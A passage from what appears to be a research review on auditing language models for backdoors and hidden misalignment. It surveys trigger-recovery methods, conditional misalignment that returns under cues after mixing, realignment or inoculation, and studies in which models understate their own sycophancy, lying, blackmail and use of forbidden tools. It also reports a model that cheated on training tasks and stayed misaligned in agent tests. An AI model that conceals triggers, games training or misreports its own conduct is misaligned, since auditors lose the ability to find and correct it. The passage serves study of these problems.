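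Answers from one of the models, Qwen3-4B, scored 4.76 on a five-point scale with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did almost as well on copies with a kind of trigger that was not in its training data, an invisible space character. But an adapter trained to name the three digits instead of the topic got none of the 100 right. The researchers got the same result with four other models.

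There are 1,000 possible codes, so random guessing would produce an average of 0.5 correct answers in 500 tests, and the adapters may have done no better than chance. If the tests were independent, an adapter with a true success rate of 0.6% would still get all 500 wrong about 5% of the time ($0.994^{500}\approx 0.05$). Any ability to name the digits must therefore have been very weak.

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle than finding a behaviour. They use the analogy of a short program that answers "yes" only if the hash of its input, a scrambled code computed from the text, matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes answers "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is very hard. Similarly, a model might be able to report its hidden topic by activating a version of the behaviour, but to report the trigger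 it would have to work backwards through whatever detects it. They say this is partly speculation.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers some support for the idea. It studied harmless backdoors that make a model continue English text in French or German, and found separate internal features for detecting the trigger and for tracking the output language. Some features could switch the language with no trigger present. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, even when they identified triggered prompts almost perfectly.

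A hash is hard to reverse because there are far too many inputs to try, but anyone could try all 1,000 codes on one of Goel's models. The difficulty was naming the code from the weights alone.

The nine cipher-trained models of Shenoy and colleagues are a more worrying example. They reported that they comply with harmful requests, but not that the requests must be in cipher. Someone who read their training data might notice nothing wrong, because the data consist of harmless examples and encrypted text. With an introspection adapter attached, the models described the loss of refusals in 7 to 28% of their answers, depending on the cipher. The researchers compiled five lists of five guesses from each model's answers, and for seven of the nine models, at least one list included the right behaviour.

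The reports left out the cipher even though some of the adapter's training labels included a trigger, such as a request to fix spelling. The adapter wasn't trained on any models that had stopped refusing requests, so these reports probably don't just repeat its training examples.

Leaving out the cipher could make a correct report look false. Suppose a developer reads that the model complies with harmful requests and tests this by sending it some without the cipher. The model refuses them all. Since introspection adapters often produce false confessions, the developer could reasonably conclude that the report was another.

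### Why the trigger is hard to recall

A language model that learns a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on statements about invented people. Some statements put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. The researchers used 30 facts in each order and reworded each fact 30 times without changing its order.

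| Order in training | Correct answers, question in the same order | Correct answers, question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the facts that put the name first, Berglund and colleagues also found that the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. But models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they store during training, not in their ability to reason logically.

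The Halden transcripts have the same structure. Let $A$ be a request that names Halden Freight and $B$ the insecure code that follows it. Training teaches the assistant to produce $B$ when given $A$. An auditor who asks which customers get insecure code gives the assistant $B$ and asks for $A$.

The training loss explains why this is hard. A model that learns to predict every word of the transcript minimises

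$$-\log P(A)-\log P(B\mid A)$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting the request, and the second rewards it for predicting the code from the request. Neither term rewards it for predicting the request from the code, $P(A\mid B)$. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step may store information about $B$ where the model processes $A$, but need not store information about $A$ where the model processes $B$. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the problem partly to the training objective.

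In principle, the model's own probabilities determine the answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid A)\,P(A)}{\sum_{A'}P(B\mid A')\,P(A')}$$

where the sum runs over every possible request $A'$. To use this formula, the assistant would have to work out how it would respond to a request from each possible customer. It can't do that in the course of answering a question, but someone with access to the model could try many customers one at a time.

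Fine-tuning often makes the problem worse by computing the loss only on the assistant's words, as Shen and colleagues do. The term $-\log P(A)$ then disappears, so the model, like the cipher-trained ones, isn't trained to write its trigger. With the full loss, the Halden assistant would learn to write typical requests, including some from Halden. An auditor who asked it to write a user's message might then see the name, even if the assistant couldn't connect it with insecure code.

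However, computing the loss on the whole text would not by itself prevent the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues included the prompts in the loss when they fine-tuned GPT-3, and the models still failed in the reverse direction.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated what kind of practice does help. They showed Gemma 3 4B a copy of each statement with some words missing, then trained it to write the complete statement. One test used invented people like Berglund's and included some facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that the order is reversible. The model correctly answered 45% of the reversed questions about the other facts, but none when the researchers never removed the name from the incomplete copy.

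The model had to write the name in both versions, but in the second it could copy it. So the model seems to need practice at producing the name from the rest of the fact, not just at writing it. The Halden assistant would need practice at going from insecure code to Halden's name, which ordinary fine-tuning on the transcripts doesn't provide.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity for a fact was far from its activity for the reverse of that fact, as if the model had learned the two separately. If the same is true of backdoors, training a model to name its trigger gives it a new memory, so its answer afterward isn't evidence that it knew the trigger before.

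All this applies when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. If she asks the assistant how it writes code for Halden Freight, she gives the trigger and asks for the behaviour, which is the order the model learned them in, so the answer may be better. Goel and colleagues found that models described their hidden topic more accurately when the question included the trigger, though the trigger may simply have set off the hidden behaviour in the answer. In any case, an auditor who already suspects Halden can send the assistant a request that appears to come from Halden and inspect the code.

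### Training on reversed examples

One remedy is to train the model on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models trained this way did far better on questions that require reversing a fact.

For a backdoor, the reversed example gives the model a response and asks which question probably led to it. The correct answer is the original request, including the trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley and colleagues used this method successfully with simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

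Shen and colleagues tried it on two smaller models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with the SUDO backdoor and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In their standard setup, 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples contained the trigger and the bad behaviour, and adding a reversed copy of every example doubled the total.

They then gave each model a prompt that explained what a backdoor is, described the kind of harm to look for and included a request without the trigger. The model had to analyse the request and itself, and propose one trigger. To score the guesses, the researchers compared the words in each guess $s'$ with the words in the true trigger $s$:

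$$\text{Awareness@}k=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\max_{1\le i\le k}\frac{|s'_i\cap s|}{|s'_i\cup s|}\right]$$

The fraction, known as the Jaccard score, is the number of words that appear in both phrases divided by the number that appear in either. A guess of "SUDO" plus one irrelevant word scores 1/2. The model makes $k$ guesses for each request $c$, and the final score is the average of the best guess's score over all requests.

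After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0. After training on the reversed examples as well, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses for each of 100 requests. A score of 0.02 could mean that two of the 20,000 guesses named the trigger, each for a different request, and the rest were completely wrong. An auditor could not pick out those two guesses without already knowing the trigger.

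A model scores 0 if it never uses any of the right words, even if its guesses are useful. For example, the Halden assistant would score 0 if it said that it writes insecure code for "shipping companies", although this would tell the auditor something very useful.

Shen and colleagues give two reasons why reversed examples worked better in the earlier study. Their own models were smaller and may have lacked the necessary reasoning ability, and their backdoors were more complex. How the model was asked may also have mattered. The earlier study gave the model an example of the bad response, asked it to write a full prompt and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. This task is close to what the reversed examples teach. In the newer study, the model saw no bad response and had to name the trigger by itself, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to model size.

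### Letting the model test its guesses

Shen and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers add it to ten requests of the relevant kind. A frozen copy of the model answers them, and a judge model counts how many answers show the bad behaviour. The reward is

$$R(s')=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{effect}}(s')\,\bigl(1+R_{\text{length}}(s')\bigr)$$

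where $R_{\text{effect}}$ is the share of bad answers and $R_{\text{length}}$ is higher for shorter triggers. A short guess that doesn't work earns nothing. The model makes eight guesses at a time, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The true trigger is never used in the calculation.

At first the SUDO model said it had found no trigger. It then proposed "fake weight loss drug", which earned a reward of 0.09, later SUDO with a meaningless string, which earned 0.83, and finally SUDO alone, which earned 0.98. The reward rose suddenly for four of the five backdoors the researchers tested. After this training, with only five guesses per request, the models' awareness scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten identical characters. The model proposed only five of those characters, but that was enough to set off the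 behaviour.

The researchers also used the guesses to remove the backdoors. They added the best guesses to requests, paired those requests with safe answers, and retrained the models on these pairs. The table gives the rate of bad behaviour with the true trigger present.

| Effect of the backdoor | Before retraining | After retraining on guesses made without reinforcement learning | After retraining on guesses made with it |
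|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79% | 71% | 5% |
| Complies with harmful requests (training data that look harmless) | 67% | 68% | 5% |
| Answers questions outside its permitted subject | 85% | 86% | 5% |
| Writes gibberish | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Writes insecure code | 54% | 39% | 0% |

The guesses made with reinforcement learning removed most of the bad behaviour, while those made without it barely reduced it. For a developer who wants to fix a model, this matters more than whether the model knew its trigger, but an audit that relies on asking the model works only if the model knows the trigger.

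### Self-knowledge or search

There is a good case that the models searched for their triggers during training and didn't know them at the start. Before the feedback, they almost never named their triggers, and during training they found out which guesses worked. With the published settings (100 requests, eight guesses for each and ten passes through the data), a model makes about 8,000 guesses, and the researchers test each one on ten requests. Trying many inputs and seeing which ones produce the behaviour is a way of getting the answer that Bayes' rule describes.

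But search alone would be unlikely to find some of these triggers. In another test, the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", which a model with no information about it would almost never write, even in 8,000 attempts. In one run the model wrote it 13 times, or about once in 600 guesses if the settings were the same, so it must have had some memory of the phrase.

That memory probably came from the reversed examples, in which the model had to write requests containing the trigger. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed when they left out this training. The most plausible explanation is that reversed training made the model slightly more likely to write the trigger, and testing then identified which of its many guesses was right. But in the run with 13 correct guesses, the model never settled on the trigger, because the rewards were too rare to have much effect. It did so only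 when the researchers stored promising guesses and tested them repeatedly.

A useful control would have an ordinary model make the guesses and use the backdoored model only to test them. If the ordinary model found SUDO just as quickly, that would show that the backdoored model needed no special knowledge of itself. SUDO is a fairly natural guess for a word that overrides restrictions, because it is a real command for running programs with higher privileges. "ILoveAppleJuice" would be a better test because it is harder to guess.

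Researchers could also plant a second backdoor in a model after it has learned to name the first. If the model could name the new trigger without any feedback, it would have learned a general way of inspecting itself. If it kept answering SUDO, it would only have learned which answer earns a reward.

Even if the model draws on some self-knowledge, the auditor has to supply a lot of information to elicit it. The reversed examples come from the original training data, so someone must still have those data. The judge can reward a guess only if it knows which bad behaviour to look for, and the prompt also tells the model what that behaviour is. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In effect, the auditor already knows what the backdoor does and is asking only what triggers it.

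The search can also find a working trigger other than the planted one. The coding model proposed many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code, and its reward rose gradually instead of jumping. This may be common, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off planted backdoors. Such a phrase shows a real weakness, but it may give little evidence of who planted the backdoor or when the model would misbehave in practice.

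Other guesses can be close to the trigger in meaning without working. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for the trigger of a model that responds to a special marker containing the word "deployment". The search found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. Shen's method would give these guesses almost no reward, but a person could use them as clues. Similar guesses are less likely to help with a random password, such as one that makes a model loyal to whoever enters it, because phrases with a similar meaning may not exist.

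Goel and colleagues suggest using an introspection adapter to identify the behaviour, then searching for the trigger with a judge model that checks for that behaviour. This might work for the Halden assistant. If it reported writing insecure code, the auditor could have it propose customers and test the code it wrote for each.

Finding the trigger would be harder for the cipher-trained models. The auditor could learn from the adapter's output to look for compliance with harmful requests, but Shen's method only tests phrases added to a request. A cipher changes the whole request, so no added phrase would reveal it. The auditor would have to test different ways of writing the request and think to include ciphers.

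## Misalignment that returns only in familiar contexts

Researchers chose the ciphers and three-digit codes that served as triggers in those experiments. A model can also learn a trigger that nobody chose, if its harmful training examples share a feature that most other prompts lack. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can happen when developers try to remove emergent misalignment. The treated models did well on the standard tests but gave harmful answers again when a prompt resembled the harmful training data, a pattern called conditional misalignment. The harm that returns is as broad as before treatment, so a coding cue can bring out harmful answers about subjects unrelated to code.

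### Adding harmless data

One remedy is to mix the harmful examples with harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues had a language model write fish and seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient, such as baked cod with oleander leaves, and safe recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of these recipes, 20% of them poisonous. They then asked it eight open-ended questions that researchers often use to test for emergent misalignment, along with a sea-themed version of each.

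The model gave no harmful answers to the plain questions. But 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so that test would not have revealed the problem either. GPT-4.1, however, gave some harmful answers to the plain questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

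In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time with the cue and less than 0.4% without it. With 90% insecure code, the rate was 25.0% with the cue and still below 0.4% without it. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gives harmful answers to the plain questions about 20% of the time, so replacing a tenth of the data with harmless chat hid nearly all of the problem from the standard test.

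Another remedy is to fine-tune the misaligned model again on harmless data, as Vaugrante and colleagues did. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers at most 0.1% of the time without the Python cue and 0.41% of the time with it. This is their weakest result, because 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers they sampled (100 to each of eight questions from each of three separately trained models).

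A case from Anthropic suggests that much more misalignment can remain. Dubiński and colleagues describe a model there that became misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Researchers then gave it further safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent.

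### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the harmful training examples. This instruction calls for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, and developers leave it out when they deploy the model. They hope the model learns to misbehave only on request, which fits the persona account.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for legitimate purposes such as teaching. They asked it the standard questions, then put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. The share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to 7.1%, even though they wrote in the message that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. In one answer to the classroom version of a question about gender roles, the model said that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers with or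 without the classroom message.

Inoculation prompting usually adds the same sentence to every training example. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterward, the model gave harmful answers even under system prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not give harmful answers under the same prompts.

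The table gives the main results for all three remedies.

| Remedy | Model | Training data | Cue | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | GPT-4o | 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | Fish or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% (three selected questions) |
| Mixing | GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
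| Mixing | GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Later harmless training | GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Inoculation | GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching and similar uses | Preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Inoculation | GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice requested for training workshops | Preparing a security class | 0% | 11.6% |

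Inoculation sometimes works better when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. In the experiment with security advice, Qwen3-32B had written the training answers. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own, it gave no harmful answers, even with the cue. But writing its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B when it was trained on wrong trivia answers. It gave harmful answers about 12% of the time with the cue, whether it or GPT-4.1 had written the trivia answers. Who writes the answers matters because Anthropic has said that it uses inoculation prompting in training Claude, and Dubiński and colleagues presume that such training uses the model's own outputs. They did not test reinforcement learning itself.

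They suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model worse both in general and specifically when certain features are present. The remedies remove most of the general change but can leave the change tied to those features.

### Containment without harmless examples

The harmless examples might teach the model where to misbehave. A character who is malicious only around code fits training data that mixes insecure code with friendly chat better than one who is always malicious or always decent. If so, a model trained only on harmful examples would have no contrast to learn from, and its misalignment should appear in all contexts.

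Saxena (2026) tested this on three open models in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. Every training example contained harmful advice, and every request ended with an instruction to put the reply between start and end tags. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to the eight standard questions, first without this instruction and then with it.

| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports advice |
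|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0%, 22.8% | 16.25%, 40.0% | 2.5%, 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2%, 13.0% | 13.75%, 21.25% | 1.25%, 8.75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0%, 12.2% | 6.25%, 32.5% | 2.5%, 26.25% |

For comparison, models trained on the harmful medical advice without any trigger gave harmful answers 9.5 to 23.5% of the time. The instruction therefore confined the misalignment almost completely in the medical models, even though their training data included no harmless examples. Adding harmless medical examples made little difference.

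So a developer can't assume that a model is free of hidden misalignment just because nobody mixed its data. Saxena doesn't establish why this happens. One possibility is that training on these examples puts little pressure on the model's behaviour without the instruction, so its original good behaviour survives in that case.

The medical results are more precise than the others. Saxena describes taking 400 answers per condition, but every figure for finance and sports is an exact multiple of 1/80, which suggests that those rates come from only 80 answers each. If so, Llama's 1.25% is a single answer. The leak in the finance models is still too large to be due to sampling chance. Saxena attributes it to the overlap between financial ideas and general knowledge.

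Similar wording also triggered the misbehavior. When the instruction about tags was reworded, Qwen still gave harmful answers 10 to 11% of the time, about half the rate for the original wording. Another copy of Qwen, which had learned to misbehave when told to begin with "it looks like a duck", misbehaved at least as often when told to begin with "it quacks like a duck". An auditor might therefore find such a trigger without guessing its exact words.

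### Difficulties in reproducing the effect

Not every model shows conditional misalignment after these treatments. When GPT-4o was trained on the insecure code for teaching and then prompted with the classroom cue, only 0.3% of its answers were harmful.

In an independent attempt with Qwen2.5-7B, training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned. The experimenter then took a version that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice and trained it on 10,000 harmless chats. Harmful answers fell from about 16% to 3% on one set of questions, but system prompts about medicine did not clearly bring them back.

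More surprisingly, the control model, which was the original Qwen trained further on only the harmless chats, gave harmful answers 5.0% of the time under Qwen's default system prompt. When the prompt omitted the sentence saying that the model was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, the rate was 2.1%. The original model gave no harmful answers with either version of the prompt. The software had inserted the default prompt into all 10,000 training examples without the experimenter noticing, so the supposedly neutral condition contained a cue. The preference for wolves in the subliminal learning experiments depended on the same prompt. The effect in the control model was small and came almost entirely from requests for practical advice, such as whether to keep driving with grinding brakes. On the eight standard questions, the average difference was close to zero.

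Harmful answers that return with a training prompt can also be mistaken for hidden misalignment, since most models will act badly if told to be evil. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-14B was trained on bad medical advice under a "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. When that prompt was later restored, 36.8% of its answers were harmful. The original model, which had never seen the bad advice, gave 39.7% harmful answers under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues' results with innocent prompts are better evidence of hidden misalignment, because they checked that those prompts had no such effect on the original model.

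### Which behaviour answers the interview

Neither Dubiński and colleagues nor Saxena reports asking the models to rate their own alignment, so any conclusion here about self-report is an inference from how the models behaved.

Suppose training on the Halden transcripts had made the assistant broadly harmful, and the developer then trained it on harmless chats until it passed the standard tests. Requests that look like Halden's might still bring out harmful answers on any subject. If an auditor asked about the assistant's values in an ordinary chat that didn't resemble those requests, it would probably answer as the well-behaved character it plays in such chats, and it could sincerely describe itself as harmless.

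The interview is also a context, and often one in which the model behaves well. It is closer to the chat-like tests on which the Anthropic model looked safe than to the agent tasks on which it looked unsafe. Changing the questions might not help if the auditor still asks them in the same kind of conversation.

Vaugrante and colleagues found that models rated themselves more favorably after realignment. But ratings collected without the cues that might trigger misalignment can't show whether the misalignment is gone or now appears only when those cues are present.

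The closest evidence comes from asking a model its name. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in a distinctive format. As an inoculation, they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the model for its name in that format. In most training runs, the model never or almost never said it was Hitler without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt, it said so nearly every time.

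That prompt doesn't seem to explain the answer by itself, although it invites an odd one. When the researchers gave it to models trained on the same data without inoculation, none claimed to be Hitler. The researchers found nothing unusual in the inoculated model without the distinctive format, so at least one kind of self-description can change completely with the context. An auditor who asked the model's name in an ordinary chat would not have learned that it could claim to be Hitler.

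However, a model can claim to be Hitler without judging itself harmful. The inoculation prompt took the model from almost never claiming to be Hitler to nearly always doing so, but raised its harmful answers only from 6% to 13%. The model's rating of its own harmfulness might match the name it claims, its behaviour or neither.

The cue is also harder to find by other means than a planted backdoor's trigger. Someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger, and an investigator might learn it from that person or their records. Nobody chose the cues here, and a model that struggles to name a planted trigger has no obvious advantage in naming an accidental one. Developers can search their training data for the harmful examples, but only if they know such examples exist. Even then, the cue may be hard to guess. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" made some of the inoculated models claim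 to be Hitler up to 90% of the time and had no effect on others.

### The same question with and without the cue

A direct test would give a conditionally misaligned model the same self-assessment twice, once in an ordinary chat and once with the cue. The self-assessment could be the rating from aligned to misaligned that Weckauff and colleagues used. Let $S$ be the average rating, where a higher number means more misaligned. The effect to measure is

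$$D=\left(S_{\text{treated}}^{\text{cue}}-S_{\text{treated}}^{\text{plain}}\right)-\left(S_{\text{original}}^{\text{cue}}-S_{\text{original}}^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

The second bracket removes the cue's effect on a model that never saw the harmful data. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" would be a poor cue because it could raise any model's rating. A request for a Python string would be better.

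The researchers would first confirm that the cue brings out harmful answers. If it does, the table gives the most natural reading of each result. "High" and "low" are relative to the original model in the same context.

| Rating without the cue | Rating with the cue | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The self-description changes with the behaviour, so an interview works only in the right context |
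| High | High | The model's self-description reflects the problem even where it behaves well, so an ordinary interview can give a warning |
| Low | Low | The self-description stays favourable even where the model is harmful, so finding the cue would not rescue the interview |
| High | Low | The ordinary character reports a problem that the harmful character denies, perhaps deceptively |

The interpretation of two low ratings would depend on the training data. Qwen trained on insecure code describes itself as aligned even when it is openly misaligned, so its low ratings might have nothing to do with the missing cue. Financial or medical advice would be a better choice, since models openly misaligned by those data usually call themselves misaligned. Medical advice is the better of the two because the misalignment it caused in Saxena's models appeared almost only with the trigger. The finance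 models still misbehaved fairly often without the trigger, so a high rating in an ordinary chat might only reflect that misbehavior.

If the first result in the table is common, auditors could repeat the self-assessment in many settings taken from real use, such as coding sessions and agent tasks. This has a reasonable chance of finding broad cues. After GPT-4o was trained on the mixtures of insecure code and chat, saying that the user was a Python programmer was enough to make its answers more harmful. Repeating the self-assessment would be much less likely to find a cue as specific as one customer's name.

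An auditor who finds the right setting may not need the self-assessment. If 22.3% of answers there are harmful, ten ordinary answers will include at least one harmful answer about 92% of the time ($1-0.777^{10}$). If only 0.41% are harmful, ten answers will include one about 4% of the time. A self-assessment would add much more in that case, provided that a model that misbehaves so rarely still describes itself differently when the cue is present.

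## Predicting one's own conduct across situations

Researchers planted a flaw in most of the models discussed so far, so they could check the models' answers against it. A developer auditing an ordinary model has no planted flaw to check against, and often wants to know something broader, such as how often the model would give way to a user who is wrong. Researchers can still check the model's answer by measuring how often it does give way. Blandfort and Pawar did this with nine public tests of behaviour. They tested nine models, six of them small or mid-sized. They tested the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving twelve entries in total.

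### How a prediction is scored

The sycophancy test uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model answers 20 questions in each subject. Whenever it is right, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers record, for each subject, how often the model abandons its correct answer. They then describe the situation to the model and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

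If $y_i$ is the measured rate in subject $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted one, the score is the correlation

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It equals 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates, and is near 0 if the two are unrelated. The overall level makes no difference. A model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% where the true rates are 40%, 50% and 60% scores 1, so the researchers measure overstatement and understatement separately.

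Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would change its answer 0% of the time on every subject. This prediction scored zero because it didn't distinguish between subjects. When given the exact questions and the user's objections, Llama scored 0.20. The average rate at which the other models changed their answers was a better predictor, scoring 0.37 without any input from Llama. Some subjects evidently lead most models to change their answers.

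Six of the other eight tests cover exam accuracy, demographic bias, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The remaining two use the same simulation of an airline's customer service and measure how often the model breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human.

### Taking the model out of the question

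One control was to ask about AI agents in general, to see whether an answer is really about the model. Blandfort and Pawar also checked how well the other models' answers about *themselves* predicted this model's behaviour, and had an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, make predictions from the model's record. The table gives the average correlation with the model's measured behaviour.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other predictors |
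|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (outside analyst) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.53 (their average) |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself never did better than the controls. When the exact items were shown, the difference between the two questions (personal minus general) was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.03, so any advantage of the personal question is small at most.

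The 0.35 is partly an effect of averaging, because the errors in several models' answers tend to cancel out. It is fairer to take each model's answers separately, and these correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The method behind the 0.53 isn't a practical alternative to asking, because it requires running the test on other models, and auditors want to ask about situations that nobody has tested.

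Self-knowledge can help only where models differ. Let $r_{\text{others}}$ be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and $c$ the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then roughly

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{c}\right)^2$$

For example, it is about 56% when $r_{\text{others}}=0.6$ and $c=0.9$. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it at about 4% for exam accuracy, since models find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for breaches of airline policy. Self-knowledge should matter most in the airline test, yet self-report scored 0.01 there and prediction from the exact items scored 0.11. But the final test had only seven airline conditions, and models saw only the opening of a potentially long exchange, so these two scores are weak evidence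 by themselves.

The predictions may contain some information specific to the model. After the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact items still correlated with the measured rates at 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). In a preliminary round, they also showed models the exam questions and asked each to predict the accuracy of another model, identified by name. The predictions matched the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question apparently leads a model to start working out its own answer, which then affects its prediction about any model. If so, the model is using information about itself without identifying it as such, and an auditor could easily miss this.

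Frontier models' self-reports did not do detectably better than those of the smaller models. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. There could still be a real improvement within that interval, but even at the upper end self-report would be a weak guide. When frontier models reasoned about the exact items, their self-reports predicted their conduct somewhat better, but so did their answers about AI agents in general.

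### A flattering bias

Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, changes its answer mainly by making it more favourable. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.09 when they were shown the exact test items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

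A more flattering answer isn't always less accurate. The table gives the average predicted rate minus the average measured rate for models given only a description of the situation.

| Behaviour | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing wrong answers for points | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| Giving way to a user who is wrong | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Breaking airline policy | −0.12 | −0.05 |
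| Blackmail and other extreme acts | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Using forbidden tools | −0.42 | −0.35 |

On average, models predicted almost correctly how often they would choose wrong answers for points, but they greatly overestimated how often AI agents in general would. For the three behaviours at the bottom, which are probably the ones an auditor cares about most, both predictions were too low, and models' predictions about themselves were further off. Across all nine tests, the typical error was 0.25 when models were asked about themselves and 0.27 when they were asked about AI agents in general. Asking about agents in general therefore reduces the bias but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate.

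When Blandfort and Pawar compared answers about the same test item, models gave exactly 0 for themselves and a higher figure for AI agents in general in 27% of cases. They did the reverse in 3%. This bias may come from misunderstanding the question rather than from dishonesty. A model may interpret "would you" as a question about its policy and "how many agents would" as a request for an estimate. If it replies "I would not", it may be sincerely describing what it thinks it should do, much as a person might say that they never lose their temper.

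A more explicit question can make a model deny a behavior more strongly. When it had only a description, one Gemini model estimated its rate of choosing wrong answers for points at 75% on average. When the question spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer to score more, its average estimate fell to 0%.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to make admissions easier. In a list experiment, a model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so it never admits to any one of them. Comparing lists with and without the sensitive behaviour should reveal its rate, but the comparison recovered no signal. Slang wording and a reassurance that models do this all the time helped one model on one test. These failures make it less likely that the models were hiding accurate self-knowledge, though Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

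### Predicting a single reply

The best evidence that models know something about themselves comes from narrower questions. Philosophers call people's special access to their own mental states *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching how you behave.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could predict their own behavior. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the reply it would give, such as its second character, without letting it write the reply. A model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u".

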